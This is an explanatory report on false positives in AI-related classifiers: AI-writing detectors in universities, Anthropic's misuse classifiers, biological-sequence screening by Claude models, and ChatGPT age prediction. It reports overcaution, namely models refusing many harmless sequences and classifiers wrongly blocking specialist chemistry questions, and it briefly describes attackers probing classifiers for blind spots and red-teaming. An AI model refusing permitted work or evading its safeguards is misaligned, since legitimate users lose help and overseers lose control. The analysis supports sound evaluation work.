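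THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reports that Turnitin checked the document figure on 800,000 papers written before ChatGPT existed. A test that large leaves little room for chance, but it measured the 2023 software. Turnitin's *AI writing detection model* release notes list updates in February and May 2026 and state that the May update, for Spanish, did not rescore earlier submissions. Students who submit similar work before and after an update could get different results, so a university should record which version produced each score.

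### How many honest students get flagged

Mount Royal University's *Advisory* cites a calculation by Bassett and colleagues (2026) that assumes a detector catches 90 per cent of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones. The table applies those rates to 10,000 essays, and adds a less accurate detector that wrongly flags 3.8 per cent:

| Essays written by AI | AI essays flagged | Honest essays flagged at 1 per cent | Share of flags that are right | Honest essays flagged at 3.8 per cent | Share of flags that are right |
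|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 90 | 99 | 48 per cent | 376 | 19 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 450 | 95 | 83 per cent | 361 | 55 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 1,800 | 80 | 96 per cent | 304 | 86 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 4,500 | 50 | 99 per cent | 190 | 96 per cent |

A university does not know which row applies to it, because it has no independent way to measure how many students use AI. Even in the last row, where nearly every flag is right, an honest student still has a one in 100 chance of being falsely flagged on each essay. Over 30 essays, the chance of at least one false flag is 26 per cent if the errors are independent. If the errors instead fall mainly on people who write in a certain style, fewer students will be affected, but those students will be flagged repeatedly.

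### Independent tests of the detectors

The best commercial detectors now rarely flag ordinary human prose as AI-written. The research group Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai at their default settings on 495 passages that 99 authors wrote before ChatGPT was released. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. No detector missed more than 0.7 per cent of the text that AI had written from a simple prompt. The detectors missed much more in a harder part of the test, so the absence of a flag does not show that a student worked alone.

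By the rule of three, no errors in 495 passages would support a false positive rate below about 0.6 per cent if the passages were independent. But they came from only 99 authors, and errors probably depend on the writer's style, so the test can't confidently rule out that the detector wrongly flags one writer in 33.

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared detectors under a cap on the false positive rate, which the user sets. Only Pangram met a cap of 0.5 per cent without losing accuracy. This is a sensible way for a university to choose a detector, because it starts by limiting how often honest students are wrongly flagged.

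Readers can undo a detector's cautious threshold by how they interpret its labels. Pangram and GPTZero label some documents "mixed", meaning part human and part AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on admissions essays written before ChatGPT and found very few false positives when it counted only the label "AI". When it also counted "mixed" and accepted lower-confidence GPTZero results, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold. An admissions officer who treats "mixed" as suspicious has in effect lowered the threshold, probably without realising it.

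A detector can also flag text for AI use that is real but isn't misconduct. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested published abstracts that had received only light AI editing, of a kind many universities accept. Pangram flagged 64 to 80 per cent of them and GPTZero 38 to 49 per cent. Tests on purely human and purely AI text can't reveal this problem, which may be the most common one in practice. A university that permits AI for grammar needs a detector that can distinguish AI editing from AI writing, and raising the threshold may not make that possible.

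People writing in a second language face a particular risk of being wrongly flagged. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an experiment in which seven early detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers, but almost none by American eighth-graders. The misclassified essays tended to use more predictable wording, which the detectors treated as a sign of AI. These results are too old to be strong evidence about the best current products. *Style as a Confound* (2026) examined the same question by testing 13 publicly available detectors on academic writing, but did not include Turnitin, GPTZero or Pangram. A university with many international students should ask its provider for the false positive rate on such students' work, or measure it on essays such students wrote before 2022.

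Students can contest a flag, but this is difficult because nobody can prove from the finished text who wrote it. A second detector adds little support to the first, since both may react to the same predictable wording, just as a resemblance can mislead both a witness and a face search. Earlier drafts, notes and a conversation about the argument are better evidence because they don't depend on style. Chechitelli herself advised teachers to use the score to start a dialogue. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, an open-minded dialogue is defensible, but an automatic penalty is not. Washington State University already barred staff from relying on a score alone, and it cancelled Turnitin's AI detection as of February 2026, according to Mount Royal University.

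### Classifiers that block dangerous requests

AI companies run classifiers alongside their chatbots to stop them from helping with, for example, chemical weapons. The company sets the threshold, and the chatbot withholds its answer if a classifier flags the exchange. Such requests are rare, so most flags will be false unless the false positive rate is minute. Suppose a classifier catches 95 per cent of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000. In a million requests:

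| Dangerous requests | Correctly blocked | Wrongly blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 49 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | about 1,000 | 9 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 or 10 | about 1,000 | 1 per cent |

Blocking an answer can be reasonable even in the last row, because it might prevent a catastrophe and a wrongly blocked user loses only some time. In every row, closing a user's account or reporting them to the police on the same evidence would be wrong at least half the time, so those steps need a much higher threshold or a human investigation.

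An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for specialists. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26 per cent of those from GPQA, a much harder set. If 1 per cent of a chatbot's traffic resembled the harder questions, and the classifiers wrongly blocked one in 1,000 of all other requests, the harder questions would account for over 70 per cent of wrongly blocked requests. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors, which suggests that better software will help more than a different threshold.

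*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later Anthropic system that works in two stages. A linear probe, which is a simple check that needs little computing power, screens the traffic. A more computationally demanding group of classifiers then checks the requests it flags. If the first stage flagged 5 per cent of harmless requests and the second wrongly confirmed 2 per cent of those, the system would block only one harmless request in 1,000. The first threshold can be low because a false alarm there uses little computing time and the second stage usually corrects it at once.

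The company also measured how often the system refused requests in its first week of real use. When dangerous requests are very rare, nearly all refusals are errors, so the overall refusal rate is a good estimate of the false positive rate. Measuring it doesn't require a labelled test set, but it can't be used to estimate how many dangerous requests the system fails to refuse.

Some safeguards have no adjustable score. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three of Anthropic's models to screen biological sequences, some of them toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83 per cent of the toxins and 38 per cent of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76 per cent and 7 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the toxins. If one sequence in 1,000 were a toxin, about one in 450 of Sonnet's refusals and one in 90 of Opus's would involve a toxin. A laboratory that relied on these refusals could trade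 misses for false alarms only by changing models. It would also have to decide whether to count a refusal as a detection, a choice that changed the measured detection rate about tenfold.

### Why deliberate evasion is different

A blurred image can make face recognition harder without anyone trying to defeat the software, but someone who wants dangerous help from a chatbot can look for requests that the chatbot's safety classifier gets wrong. The share of past attacks that the classifier caught is therefore a poor forecast of the share it will catch next month. Conformal prediction's guarantee no longer holds for the same reason.

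Anthropic therefore also had people try to defeat its classifiers, which is called red-teaming, and counted the serious weaknesses they found per thousand queries. This measures how much effort an attack takes, which is more useful here than a fixed detection rate. The result depends on the testers' skill and persistence, so a company has to repeat the exercise as attackers learn. Fixing a weakness usually requires retraining the classifier, because lowering the threshold far enough to catch the new attack might block many ordinary users.

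The risk of evasion also limits how much a provider can disclose. A police force has little reason to hide its face recognition threshold, but an AI company that published the exact threshold of its misuse classifier might help people stay just below it. The company can still publish how often it blocks harmless requests in chemistry, biology and other fields, which would let affected users judge whether the burden is fair.

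### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI uses a classifier to decide which ChatGPT users are probably under 18. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including the age of the account, the hours when someone is active, patterns of use and the age the person gave. ChatGPT then limits content such as graphic violence and sexual role play for those users. If OpenAI is not confident about a user's age, it applies the teenage settings, which amounts to a low threshold for treating someone as a minor.

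That choice is easy to defend because a wrongly flagged adult keeps the account and can have the decision reversed. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that an outside company, Persona, checks a live selfie, an identity document or both. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting their age. Few other systems discussed here give the affected person such a direct remedy.

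In January 2026 OpenAI promised that wrongly flagged users would always have a fast, simple way to confirm their age, but its help page now says that the availability of verification varies by account. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults also object to handing over more personal details to correct the company's mistake. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days and OpenAI never receives it, which reduces the loss of privacy but does not eliminate it.

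OpenAI's announcement and help page give no error rates. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million minors. The number of adults wrongly flagged is unknown. If one user in ten were a minor and the system wrongly flagged 5 per cent of adults, about two thirds of flagged users would be under 18. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of adults, about nine in ten would be.

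Error rates matter more for minors misclassified as adults, because the correction process doesn't help them. An adult who loses features will complain, but a 15-year-old who gets the adult version has little reason to, so OpenAI would learn about only one kind of error from complaints. The harm from missing a minor also depends on what adults are allowed to see. OpenAI planned an "adult mode" with erotic content, which its advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed, and the company postponed it. If it had launched, every missed minor would have had access to that content, and the same threshold that was acceptable for the existing service might have become too lax.
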